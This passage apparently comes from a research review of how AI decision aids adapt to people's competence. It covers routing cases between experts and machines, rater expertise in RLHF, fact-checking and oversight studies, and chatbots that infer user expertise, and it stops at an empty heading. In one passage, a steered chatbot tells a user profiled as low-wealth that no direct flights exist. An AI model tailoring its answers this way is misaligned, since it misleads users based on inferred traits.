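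Tailor and colleagues instead train a network on many experts. The network takes a new case and a small set of an expert's past decisions, with the right answers, and learns to predict whether that expert would get the new case right. A new doctor might diagnose a few old cases before a shift, and the network could then route cases to her without further training. One version gives more weight to past decisions on similar cases, so if the new image shows a car, it relies mainly on how the expert did on other cars. When an expert has no record, the network leaves nearly 99% of cases to the machine.

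The experiments used everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, but all the experts were simulated. Each expert was always right on one category, or on five for traffic signs. On everything else, they had a probability *s* of being right and otherwise guessed. The network was trained on ten experts and tested with five of these and five new ones. When *s* was low, so that the experts had very different strengths, the new method was clearly more accurate than a system that treated everyone as the average expert. This advantage shrank as *s* rose and the experts became more alike, as expected from the earlier calculation of *G* and *L*.

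Simulated experts like these are much easier to profile than real ones. For the everyday images, the network received 50 past decisions across ten categories, or about five per category. At the lowest setting of *s*, an expert is right about 19% of the time outside their speciality, so they would get five out of five right in such a category about once in 4,000 tries. A real doctor might be right 90% of the time on one kind of case and 70% on another. That doctor would get five out of five right 59% of the time on the first kind and 17% on the second, so a hospital could learn very little from five cases of each.

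The network also needs many experts' decisions to train on. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce this need by generating artificial decisions from a few real ones by each expert. A routing system trained on the artificial decisions came close to the best achievable performance and worked for experts who were not in its training data. But artificial decisions add no new information about an expert, so if the few real ones are unrepresentative, the artificial ones will probably be unrepresentative too, and there will be more of them.

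### Narrowing the options

A system can also divide the decision itself by ruling out some options and letting the person choose among the rest. The person then doesn't have to judge when to trust the machine.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The machine's first choice is right 80% of the time, and the right answer is among its top three 95% of the time. A person who picks the right answer from those three 90% of the time when it is there will score 85.5%, better than the machine, and would need only about 84% (80 ÷ 95) to match it. People who are good at choosing should get a longer list, since it is more likely to contain the right answer, while others should get a shorter one, down to a single option that leaves the decision to the machine.

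*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the possible actions at each step, and the player chose from those left. Another algorithm searched for the best amount of freedom to give players. Players using the system did about 30% better than those playing alone and more than 2% better than the AI agent. The system therefore achieved complementarity even though the AI agent was far better than unaided people.

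Most of the 30% probably came from the AI, since it would have beaten unaided players by a wide margin on its own. The 2% is a better measure of what the players added. An aid could set the amount of freedom separately for each player, but these results don't show how much that would help.

Narrowing the options has a serious drawback for experts. In the example, the right answer is missing from the list 5% of the time, and the person can't choose it then, however sure they are. Narrowing also adds nothing new when a question has only two possible answers, because removing one settles the question. Bail decisions and many diagnoses would therefore need a different method.

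### Choosing among people who rate AI output

AI developers also need to weigh judgements by competence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of an AI's outputs or actions, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the AI to do what the reward model scores highly, so the raters' mistakes can end up in the AI's behaviour.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, pointed out that these methods treated all feedback as if it came from one person. They modelled the chance that a rater prefers the better of two options as:

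1 / (1 + e^(−β × *d*))

Here *d* is how much better one option is than the other, and β is the rater's expertise on that comparison. If *d* is 1, a rater with a β of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a β of 1 and 50% for a β of 0. The log-odds of picking the better option are β × *d*, which is the weight from the earlier derivation. A system that knew each rater's β could give expert answers more weight, or send each question to the rater most likely to get it right.

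Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried the second approach with four simulated raters, each an expert on a different part of the task. The AI had to learn to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simple figure walk. The average final scores for balancing and walking were 396 and 259 when the system picked raters at random, and 756 and 890 when it always asked the most expert rater. The balancing scores varied a lot over only five runs, so the walking result is more convincing.

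They also tried to choose questions that suited the raters, by comparing behaviours similar enough to fall within one rater's expertise. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparisons between similar behaviours provide little information for training the reward model.

The researchers gave the system each rater's β, so these scores show how much perfect knowledge of expertise would help. With real raters, the system would have to estimate β, which proved difficult in early attempts.

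### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used real raters and the AI's confidence in their fact-checking study. The AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help, and their majority answer for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, so these figures alone would favour leaving every judgement to the AI.

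However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority answer 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The rule needed no profile of any rater, only evidence that raters as a group did better on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. But the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

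They then tested nine kinds of help against no help, with about 72 people in each group. The table shows how some of these kinds of help affected results on these 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
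| The AI's verdict | Rose | Fell, but not significantly |
| The AI's verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters overrelied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning. Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Raters could use it without knowing what the AI had concluded, so the AI's mistakes did less harm. The two opposing arguments were long, and raters may have ignored them.

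Jain and colleagues collected more answers from raters who had the evidence. The majority answer was correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers let people from earlier waves take part again. In the last wave, the same system reached 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters.

### Harder tests of oversight

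Fact-checking may be an unusually good task for routing, because the AI was fairly well calibrated and raters could look things up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on questions that also covered expert knowledge, long documents and deception. On the test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish its 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from zero.

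Raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have gained less than 9 points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The rules used the AI for at least 93% of all questions.

In one set of deception tasks, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. This suggests that a better system might use a competence profile to route cases by kind instead of by confidence.

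Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built a larger test of 3,957 items in which people and AI were more evenly matched. The items included conversations in which an AI might be lying and plans that might be unsafe. Unassisted groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect routing between the two would have scored 78%.

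If the raters' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the raters would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's mistakes, or 21.7% of all items. The actual figure was only 12.7% of all items, because people and AI found many of the same items hard. Sonnet's errors still correlated less with the raters' (0.41) than with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so pairing either model with a person was better than pairing the two models.

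None of this produced a reliable gain. Shi and colleagues tried several routing rules in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of rater. The best rule for each combination was still, on average, 0.3 points worse than using the raters or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Better calibration did not make confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rule that looked at the content of each item found more of the cases where people were right, but it also overruled more of the AI's correct answers.

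AI help reduced what the raters had to contribute. One group of raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short explanation. Another group worked through smaller questions that Gemini had prepared and mostly answered.

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, candidates from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
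| All items, smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes with either kind of help. The researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they showed people two candidate answers to questions the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

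These results also weaken the case for short lists of options. The earlier example assumed that people pick the right answer from a list 90% of the time when the list includes it. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11% of the time. These were Sonnet's hardest cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people choosing from a list can outperform the machine only by correcting its first choice in cases like these.

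Help can also distort the routing rule's choices. Raters who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions were more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often, and the combined result was slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than with unassisted raters. This is another reason to ask people how confident they are before showing them advice.

The routing rules in both projects used confidence or the content of the case, and none used an individual rater's track record. Shi and colleagues' 416 raters averaged about 86 judgements each. With that many judgements, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for each rater's overall accuracy and much larger for their accuracy at spotting lies or unsafe plans.

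## Choosing the form of help for each person

Routing takes some decisions away from the person. Where a person has to make every decision, as judges do in bail hearings, an aid can only choose what to show them. It might show nothing, a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, or other people's opinions. The fitted aids in *Who Should I Trust* made this choice by comparing the person's chance of being right with the AI's. But that comparison doesn't predict how the person will respond, and they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Other aids are designed to predict the response, either by testing different forms of help on people or by modelling how people respond to advice.

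### Learning by trial and error

Modiste, the tool by Bhatt and colleagues, starts with no information about a new user and treats choosing the form of help as a contextual bandit problem. The term "bandit" comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and must learn which pays best while paying for every try. In Modiste, the forms of help correspond to the machines, and the best one can depend on the case.

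Modiste usually shows the form of help with the lowest estimated error for the case, but sometimes tries others. One version estimates the error by averaging the person's errors on the most similar past cases, and another fits a linear formula to the features of the case. After each decision, Modiste immediately shows the person whether their decision and the help were right.

Modiste doesn't need separate estimates of competence and advice-taking behaviour, because it directly measures the accuracy that results from both. But it has to try each form of help on a person to learn how well that form works for them. In the experiments, each participant judged 100 images or answered 60 questions. With three forms of help and five kinds of image, 100 images allow fewer than seven tries per combination on average.

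Seven tries with each form of help can reveal only large differences between them. If a person is right 90% of the time with one form and 30% with another, the worse form has less than a 1% chance of looking at least as good as the better one. If the true figures are 80% and 70%, the worse form will look better 22% of the time and tie another 22%.

Bhatt and colleagues describe three expertise profiles, which determine how much a person's decisions can improve when an aid chooses the form of help. People with an "invariant" profile do about equally well with every form, so the choice matters little. People with a "strictly better" profile do best with the same form on every kind of case, so the aid only has to find that form. People with a "varying" profile need different forms for different kinds of case, as Alice does in the worked example.

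The researchers tested Modiste on two tasks. In the first, people named the animal in an image, either alone, with an AI's prediction, or with several other people's answers. The researchers corrupted some images so that each form of help worked for different animals. The AI got clear images of deer and cats, the other people got clear images of horses and frogs, and everyone got clear images of birds. In the second task, people answered exam questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022.

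Before the main experiment, the researchers measured 20 people's accuracy with each form of help, then simulated users with the same strengths. The table shows how many percentage points each rule's error rate was above the lowest possible rate for simulated users with varying profiles.

| Rule | Images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never help | 50 | 22 |
| Always show the AI's answer | 35 | 12 |
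| Always show other people's answers | 27 | |
| Common rule learned from 10 users | 15 | 12 |
| Modiste, using similar past cases | 8 | 5 |

Eighty new people then took part in the main experiment, 30 with images and 50 with exam questions. On the images, the version of Modiste that used similar past cases led to significantly fewer errors than any other rule, including the common rule. However, the corruption was the same for everyone, so the best form of help probably depended more on the animal than on the person. A better common rule might have prevented many of the same errors, so the result is stronger evidence for fitting help to the case than for fitting it to the person.

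On the exam questions, most people did better with the language model's answers than without them. People also did better with Modiste than with no help, but on average no better than when they always saw the model's answers. The model was weak at mathematics, and Modiste often learned to give no help on mathematics questions to people who were good at them. Modiste arrived at a different rule for each participant, but each made only 60 decisions, so the rules would probably have differed even if everyone had the same strengths.

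The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Each group that answered exam questions had 10 people, and the comparison used each person's last 10 decisions. At an accuracy of 70%, those 100 decisions give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With a current language model, the benefit would probably be even smaller, because the model would make few mistakes in elementary mathematics and Modiste would rarely improve decisions by hiding the model's answers.

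### Aiming at accuracy or at learning

An aid can avoid experimenting on each new user by learning from other people first. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this with reinforcement learning in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning finds which actions lead to the most reward, including reward that comes later, so they could train one aid to make people's decisions more accurate and another to teach people the task.

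Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, a set with pilates might be better than one with running. The aid could show nothing, an explanation alone (such as that pilates supports flexibility), a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The aid based its choice on five things:

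- the person's need for cognition, meaning how much they like effortful thinking, measured with four questions
- their score on three questions at the start, without help
- their score so far on questions of the same kind
- which of four considerations decided the question, such as safety or the fictional person's goal
- whether the AI's recommendation was right

The fourth item had four possible values and each of the others had two, which makes 64 possible situations. The third item could include answers that people gave with the AI's help, so it is not a measure of competence.

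To collect training data, the researchers gave 142 people varying forms of help. The reward for each decision was:

reward = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person's decision was right, and *d* is 1 if they later answered a question of the same kind correctly without help. To train for accuracy, the researchers set λ to 0 and ignored future rewards, so the aid learned which form of help led to the most correct decisions in each situation. To train for learning, they set λ to 1 and gave future rewards nearly full weight.

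The data contained much less information about learning than about accuracy. Each person made 24 decisions in the part of the study that included help but answered only six later test questions, for totals of 3,408 decisions and 852 test answers. Even the decisions averaged only about 13 for each combination of situation and form of help.

The two aids learned different rules. The one trained for accuracy mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, this aid usually gave no help to people with a high need for cognition, and either no help or the button to people with a low need. Those two options had similar effects for people with a low need, who clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need.

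The aid trained for learning withheld help less often. For people with a low need for cognition, it favoured explanations without recommendations, which leave the person to work out the answer. It made similar choices whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers think this was because even the explanations for wrong recommendations were factually correct, so people could still learn from them.

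Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested these rules. In both, people using the aid trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition scored 75% with this aid, against 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77%, against 73% for the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant, so these groups achieved complementarity.

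Improving learning was harder. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final test if their aid had been trained for learning instead of accuracy. But they did no better than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation, and the second experiment found no significant overall difference in learning among six aids. People using the one trained equally for both aims made decisions about as accurate as those of people using the aid trained only for accuracy. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

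The gains in accuracy depended on information that a real aid wouldn't have. Buçinca and colleagues intended the fifth item to represent the AI's uncertainty, but they based it on whether the AI's recommendation was actually right, a simplification they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a choice between two options, an aid with that information could always recommend the right one.

Even with this information, people gained less than they could have. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time without help and 75% with it. They would have scored about 88% if they had followed every correct recommendation and decided the remaining questions as well as they did alone.

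The experiments also don't show how much the information about the person added. None of the comparison aids had information about when the AI was wrong, so the aid trained for accuracy might have beaten them even without information about its user. To test whether need for cognition mattered, the researchers randomly reassigned people's scores 1,000 times and retrained the aids. The real scores produced significantly different rules for the two groups when the aim was learning, but not when it was accuracy. An aid that teaches may therefore need more information about its user's habits of thought than one designed only to get the current decision right.

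Making people think may not always protect them from bad advice. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. They may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it convincing. The evidence that they learned more is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04), since the comparison of all six aids found no difference.

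### Allowing for rejected advice and lost time

TeamRules, a method developed by Wolczynski and colleagues, considers two things that the other designs leave out of their calculations: the chance that an expert will accept a piece of advice, and the cost of considering it. The expert first makes a decision and says how confident they are. If the aid then contradicts them, the expected loss is:

*A* × (loss from taking the advice) + (1 − *A*) × (loss from keeping their decision) + *c*

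Here *A* is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, and *c* is the penalty for considering it. If *c* is 0.1, ten contradictions count as much as one wrong decision.

With two possible answers, either the expert or the aid must be right when they disagree. Let *q* be the chance that it is the aid. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, contradicting the expert is worthwhile when:

*A* × (2*q* − 1) > *c*

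Suppose the aid has a 75% chance of being right and *c* is 0.1. If the expert has a 40% chance of accepting the advice, the expected benefit is 0.2, which is more than *c*, so the aid should give the advice. If the chance of acceptance is only 15%, the expected benefit is 0.075, which is less than *c*, so the aid should withhold the advice even though it is probably right.

Wolczynski and colleagues assume that people accept more advice when the AI seems more confident than they feel. TeamRules gives advice as if-then rules, each with a confidence equal to how often it was right on past cases. TeamRules searches for the set of rules that minimises the total loss for a particular expert, which favours rules that cover the expert's weaknesses and are reliable enough to persuade them.

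A less accurate model can be the better aid because its mistakes do no harm on cases where it gives no advice. In the worked example, Alice is right on 90% of type A cases and scores 87.5% overall if the aid advises her only on type B. If another aid were right on only 50% of type A cases but 95% of type B, its overall accuracy would be 72.5%, compared with 80% for the original. Yet Alice would score 92.5% overall if it advised her only on type B.

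Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loan applications and employee departures, using simulated experts. In one heart disease test, the expert was right 83% of the time and a model trained only for accuracy was right 78% of the time. Getting that model's advice on every case left the expert worse off, even when the test ignored the burden of considering it. In other tests, such a model was more accurate than the expert but still did more harm than good once the burden of contradictory advice was counted. TeamRules did better than the alternatives, mainly because it gave no advice when the benefit didn't justify that burden.

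In another test, a simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about both. TeamRules gave 65% of its advice on women, although most of the patients were men. It also chose more reliable rules for women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as that of the model trained only for accuracy.

In the most revealing test, a missed case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The simulated doctor missed 40% of cases in younger patients, and TeamRules corrected 71% of these errors, compared with 49% for the model trained only for accuracy. But it led the doctor to raise more false alarms, so total wrong diagnoses rose by 18%. When TeamRules contradicted the doctor, it was right only 35% of the time. This can still be worthwhile, because if one avoided miss makes up for three false alarms, advice to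 diagnose the disease needs to be right only a quarter of the time.

A real doctor might see it differently, because TeamRules' average stated confidence in these contradictions was 87%. A rule can be right 87% of the time overall and still be wrong in most disagreements with a good doctor. If the doctor is right 95% of the time and the two make errors independently, the rule is right in only about 26% of their disagreements. TeamRules shows the doctor the overall figure, which doesn't take the disagreement into account.

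A real doctor who noticed how often this confident advice was wrong would probably start to ignore it. The simulated doctor keeps responding to advice in the same way, because the model of their response doesn't change with experience. So the simulations can't show whether real experts would keep listening to an aid that follows this strategy.

### Keeping trust and correcting mistakes

Loss of trust is the main concern of Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. They assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident, but notice whether it agrees with them. When people are unsure, their chance of following the aid equals the share of their confident decisions that it agrees with. Their accuracy on the cases where they are unsure is then:

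*r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

Here *r* is the rate of agreement on confident decisions, *m* is the aid's accuracy on the uncertain cases, and *h* is the person's own accuracy on them.

Suppose a person feels confident on half of their cases and is right on 90% of those. On the other half, they would be right 50% of the time without help. The table compares an aid that is good at correcting errors, an aid that is good at keeping trust, and a system that switches between them.

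| Aid | Agrees when the person is confident | Right when the person is unsure | Person's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors | 70% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Keeps trust | 95% | 65% | 77.1% |
| Switches | 95% | 80% | 84.3% |

Under these assumptions, contradicting a person's confident mistakes doesn't help. The person ignores the correction and then trusts the aid less when they need it. But a model trained to agree with people when they are confident may become less accurate when they need its help.

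Amin and colleagues prove that this trade-off can become very steep for a single logistic regression model, in which one set of weights has to serve both aims. As the model approaches the best possible agreement with the person, each further gain in agreement requires giving up more accuracy on the uncertain cases. This happens when the two aims require opposite changes to the weights. A more flexible model might learn to treat the two sets of cases differently, so the proof doesn't mean that all single models face the same limit.

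One solution is to train two models. One learns to predict what people will say when they are confident, and the other learns the right answers to cases where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to ask how confident the person is.

Researchers tested this on images of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five breeds of dog, which people often confuse. They used 4,644 answers about 500 images to estimate people's accuracy and confidence, then simulated how people would respond to advice. Without advice, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

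| Aid | Aid alone | Person with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for both aims | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People were 6 points more accurate when their advice switched between two models than when it came from the model trained only for accuracy, and 4.2 points more accurate than with the best single model. Amin and colleagues report gains of up to 9% and 6%, which are percentages of the lower scores. The model trained to help unsure people was a slightly better adviser than the one trained only for accuracy, even though it was about 9 points less accurate on its own. This fits Wolczynski and colleagues' argument that the most accurate model isn't always the best adviser.

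Better trust may not explain most of the 6-point gain. The two-model system was almost 13 points more accurate on its own than the model trained only for accuracy, so it also gave much better advice. The researchers had stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. A fairer test would compare the two-model system with a single model that is right 82.6% of the time.

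The people in the simulation also scored 7.5 points lower than the two-model system did alone. They would have done better by always following it, so this is not complementarity. The system could still be useful where a person must make the decision and won't always follow advice, but the result depends on whether trust works as the formula assumes.

Another problem with training an aid to agree with people is that it learns to repeat their confident answers even when those answers are wrong. In the simulation this does no harm, since people ignore the aid when they are confident. In practice, a doctor who sees an AI agree with a wrong diagnosis may become more confident in it and decide not to order another test. An aid could avoid this by staying silent, as TeamRules sometimes does, but Amin and colleagues' model doesn't cover how silence affects trust.

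### What each design needs to know

The designs differ most in the data they need.

| Design | Before use | During use | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modiste | Nothing about the person | The right answer after every decision | 80 people |
| Buçinca and colleagues' aids | Decisions and test answers from 142 other people | The person's need for cognition and scores, and whether the AI is right | 1,280 people |
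| TeamRules | The expert's own decisions, confidence and responses to advice | A first decision and a confidence rating on each case | Simulated experts |
| Amin and colleagues' two models | Other people's answers and confidence | Nothing about the person | Simulated people |

Only Modiste and TeamRules build a profile of the individual. Buçinca and colleagues' aids sort people into a few broad groups, and the two-model system adapts to the image and a typical person's confidence about it. TeamRules needs the most from each expert, who has to work through practice cases with known answers before the aid can start. The expert also has to make a first decision on every later case, so TeamRules saves them little time.

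Delayed feedback is a serious problem for Modiste. Suppose a doctor sees 10 relevant patients a week and learns six months later whether each diagnosis was right. The doctor will have made about 260 decisions before Modiste receives any feedback, more than twice as many as any participant made in the experiments. After that, the feedback will always reflect the doctor's performance six months earlier. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. One option is to run Modiste first on archived cases whose correct diagnoses are known.

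The other designs cope better with delayed feedback because they do most of their learning before use, so their designers can wait until all the outcomes are known. But their rules don't change when the person does, unless someone collects new data and retrains the aid. Buçinca and colleagues' aids also use the person's score so far, and this part of the profile would be out of date if feedback were delayed.

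The kind of harm a wrong estimate does depends on which quantity is wrong. Suppose the aid uses the rule derived from TeamRules' loss, with *q* at 75% and *c* at 0.1, and estimates a 40% chance that the expert will accept its advice when the true chance is 15%. It will give advice when it shouldn't, but the net loss is only 0.025 mistakes per contradiction. The advice still improves the expert's decisions slightly, though not enough to justify the time it takes.

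An aid that overestimates its expert's weaknesses is a bigger risk than one that misjudges how willing the expert is to listen. If the aid is right in only 40% of disagreements instead of 75%, and the expert accepts 40% of its advice, each contradiction adds the equivalent of 0.18 mistakes, counting the time it takes. The advice makes the expert's decisions worse, so a more persuasive aid would do more harm.

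Wolczynski and colleagues tested the less dangerous error by adding noise to the estimates of whether an expert would accept advice. TeamRules became less useful as the noise increased, but it still avoided most of the losses that advice can cause. They also checked each aid on a separate set of safe cases and switched it off if it didn't seem to help the expert, which reduced the losses slightly further. In Amin and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of using two models also shrank gradually as the system made more mistakes about which model to use.

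Modiste can correct its mistakes if it keeps trying different forms of help, but each trial may give someone worse help than they would otherwise have had. With a new user, it has to try these forms before it has enough data to identify the harmful ones.

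## Conversational assistants that infer a user's expertise

Most of the aids described so far learn about people from decisions with known answers. A chatbot rarely has such data, because it answers questions without seeing what people decide and seldom learns whether they were right. To adapt to its users' competence, it has to infer that competence from what they write.

Users sometimes state their credentials, and their vocabulary and the quality of their questions offer further clues. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a feature OpenAI introduced in June 2026 that lets ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". This information might show that someone earns a good salary and owns shares, but not whether they choose shares well. Researchers who study conversations therefore usually estimate how much a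 user knows about a topic, which may predict competence but isn't the same thing.

Each clue to a user's expertise can mislead. In *RecQuest* (2025), a study of conversations with recommender systems, experts mentioned an average of 9.0 specific product attributes per conversation and novices 6.8. The groups differ, but any cutoff could still misclassify many individuals. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, point out that anyone can copy a jargon-filled question from the web. Experts can also look like novices. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, describe a participant who asked a chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks. The participant claimed to be an expert on the subject, but a language model given only the question treated its breadth as a sign of a novice.

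### How well models infer expertise from text

The largest study, *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4-Turbo to sort the users in 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into five levels of expertise. The model labelled 63.9% of them novices and only 1.6% experts, but the study had no independent measure of expertise.

To check the labels, three of the researchers each read 50 conversations. They used three levels because they found five very hard to tell apart. They agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had put about 76% of all users in the lowest two of its five levels. A program that labeled everyone a beginner might have agreed with the researchers about as often.

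Park and colleagues had forty university students ask a chatbot a total of 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their own expertise for each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The researchers also recorded how the students typed, since experts tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly. GPT-4.1 then estimated each rating.

| Method | Average error, in levels |
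|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.16 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Text alone | 0.49 |
| Text and typing | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues report this as a 65.7% reduction in error compared with the earlier method. But the earlier method had a larger average error than a program that always guessed "novice" would have had. Just over half of the ratings were "novice", so that program's average error would have been about 0.95.

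The new method also had an advantage that a chatbot wouldn't have with a new user. For each estimate, the model received ten other questions from the same person and that person's ratings. It could do well by relying on the person's usual self-rating, and in one published example it gave an earlier "beginner" rating as a reason for its answer. The researchers didn't compare it with a rule that repeats a person's usual rating, so it isn't clear how much the estimates depended on the new question. When the ten examples came from other people, the estimates were worse.

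An assistant could instead ask the user a question or two before answering. Cao and Huang's system, PASSING, asks what the user knows and how they would approach the problem, then uses the replies to choose one of five levels. With an average of 1.2 questions, it chose the right level 77% to 87% of the time for simulated users and 56% to 77% of the time for human users. Methods that asked no questions were right 16% to 22% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

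This comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking. The users' opening questions came from exam datasets, and the researchers assigned the levels of expertise themselves, so the wording of a question gave almost no clue to the level. The questions real users write reveal at least something about their expertise. The human participants were also playing a role, with a list of the concepts someone at their level should know. Real people's knowledge is patchier and probably harder to classify.

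A follow-up question can give the assistant an answer to check, which the user's vocabulary can't. Suppose 20% of users are experts, and the assistant asks a question that experts get right 90% of the time and other people 30% of the time. A right answer triples the odds that the user is an expert, raising the probability from 20% to 43%. A second right answer to an equally good question raises it to 69%. Two questions are therefore useful but far from conclusive, and users who came for an answer may not tolerate many more.

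### A user model inside the language model

A chatbot may adapt to its users even if nobody has designed it to estimate their expertise. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open model from Meta. They had language models write 4,500 conversations with imaginary users who had some schooling, a high school education or a college education. They then trained linear probes to recognise each level. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model into a probability.

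The probes identified the user's education with up to 96% accuracy on conversations held out from training. Language models invented the users, though, so the probes may have learned to recognise stereotypes. GPT-4 could not reliably identify the users' education from the same conversations unless someone stated it.

The researchers also showed that this information affects the model's answers. They changed its internal state while it was answering:

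new state = old state + *N* × direction

A second set of probes had linked the direction used here to a certain kind of user, and *N* sets the strength of the change. Each of 30 questions received two answers, one for a college-educated user and one for a user with some schooling. GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was for which user in all 30 pairs.

Many of these differences, such as simpler wording, could be harmless. But when the researchers made the same kind of change for wealth, one answer changed in substance. Asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

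A dashboard called TalkTuner shows users what a conversational model has inferred about them and lets them change those inferences. A user could then check whether a different profile produces a different answer, but only if they thought to try it.

### Three ways to answer a novice

An assistant that takes its user for a novice can use simpler words. It can also check more and give more context, for example by asking about missing facts or explaining what would change its recommendation. Or it can give a different answer, which may be worse. Simpler wording and added context can leave the recommendation unchanged, so a designer can detect a different answer by asking the same question for different users and comparing the recommendations.

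People seem to like answers written for their level. Park and colleagues invited 16 of their participants back to rate three new answers to each of their old questions, 522 questions in total. Answers written without information about the participant's expertise averaged 3.59 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for answers based on the participant's own rating and 3.98 for answers based on the model's estimate. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the model's errors did little to lower satisfaction.

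In the Copilot conversations, by contrast, Palta and colleagues found that users at every level of expertise seemed more satisfied when Copilot answered like an expert, and less satisfied when its answers were below their own level, especially on complex tasks. The study was correlational and used a language model to estimate both expertise and satisfaction, so Park and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about wording. Neither study shows whether simpler answers lead to better decisions.

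Simplifying an answer could also make it less accurate. In most of Cao and Huang's comparisons, their system's answers were rated about as accurate as those of other methods. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and simulated users, the tailored answers scored 4.08 for accuracy on one of two question sets, compared with 4.33 for a method that asked users nothing. On the other set, the scores were almost identical.

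Added context takes up the user's time, but it may be worthwhile if it lets a novice check the answer, as quoted evidence did for the less practised raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

### Worse answers for less educated users

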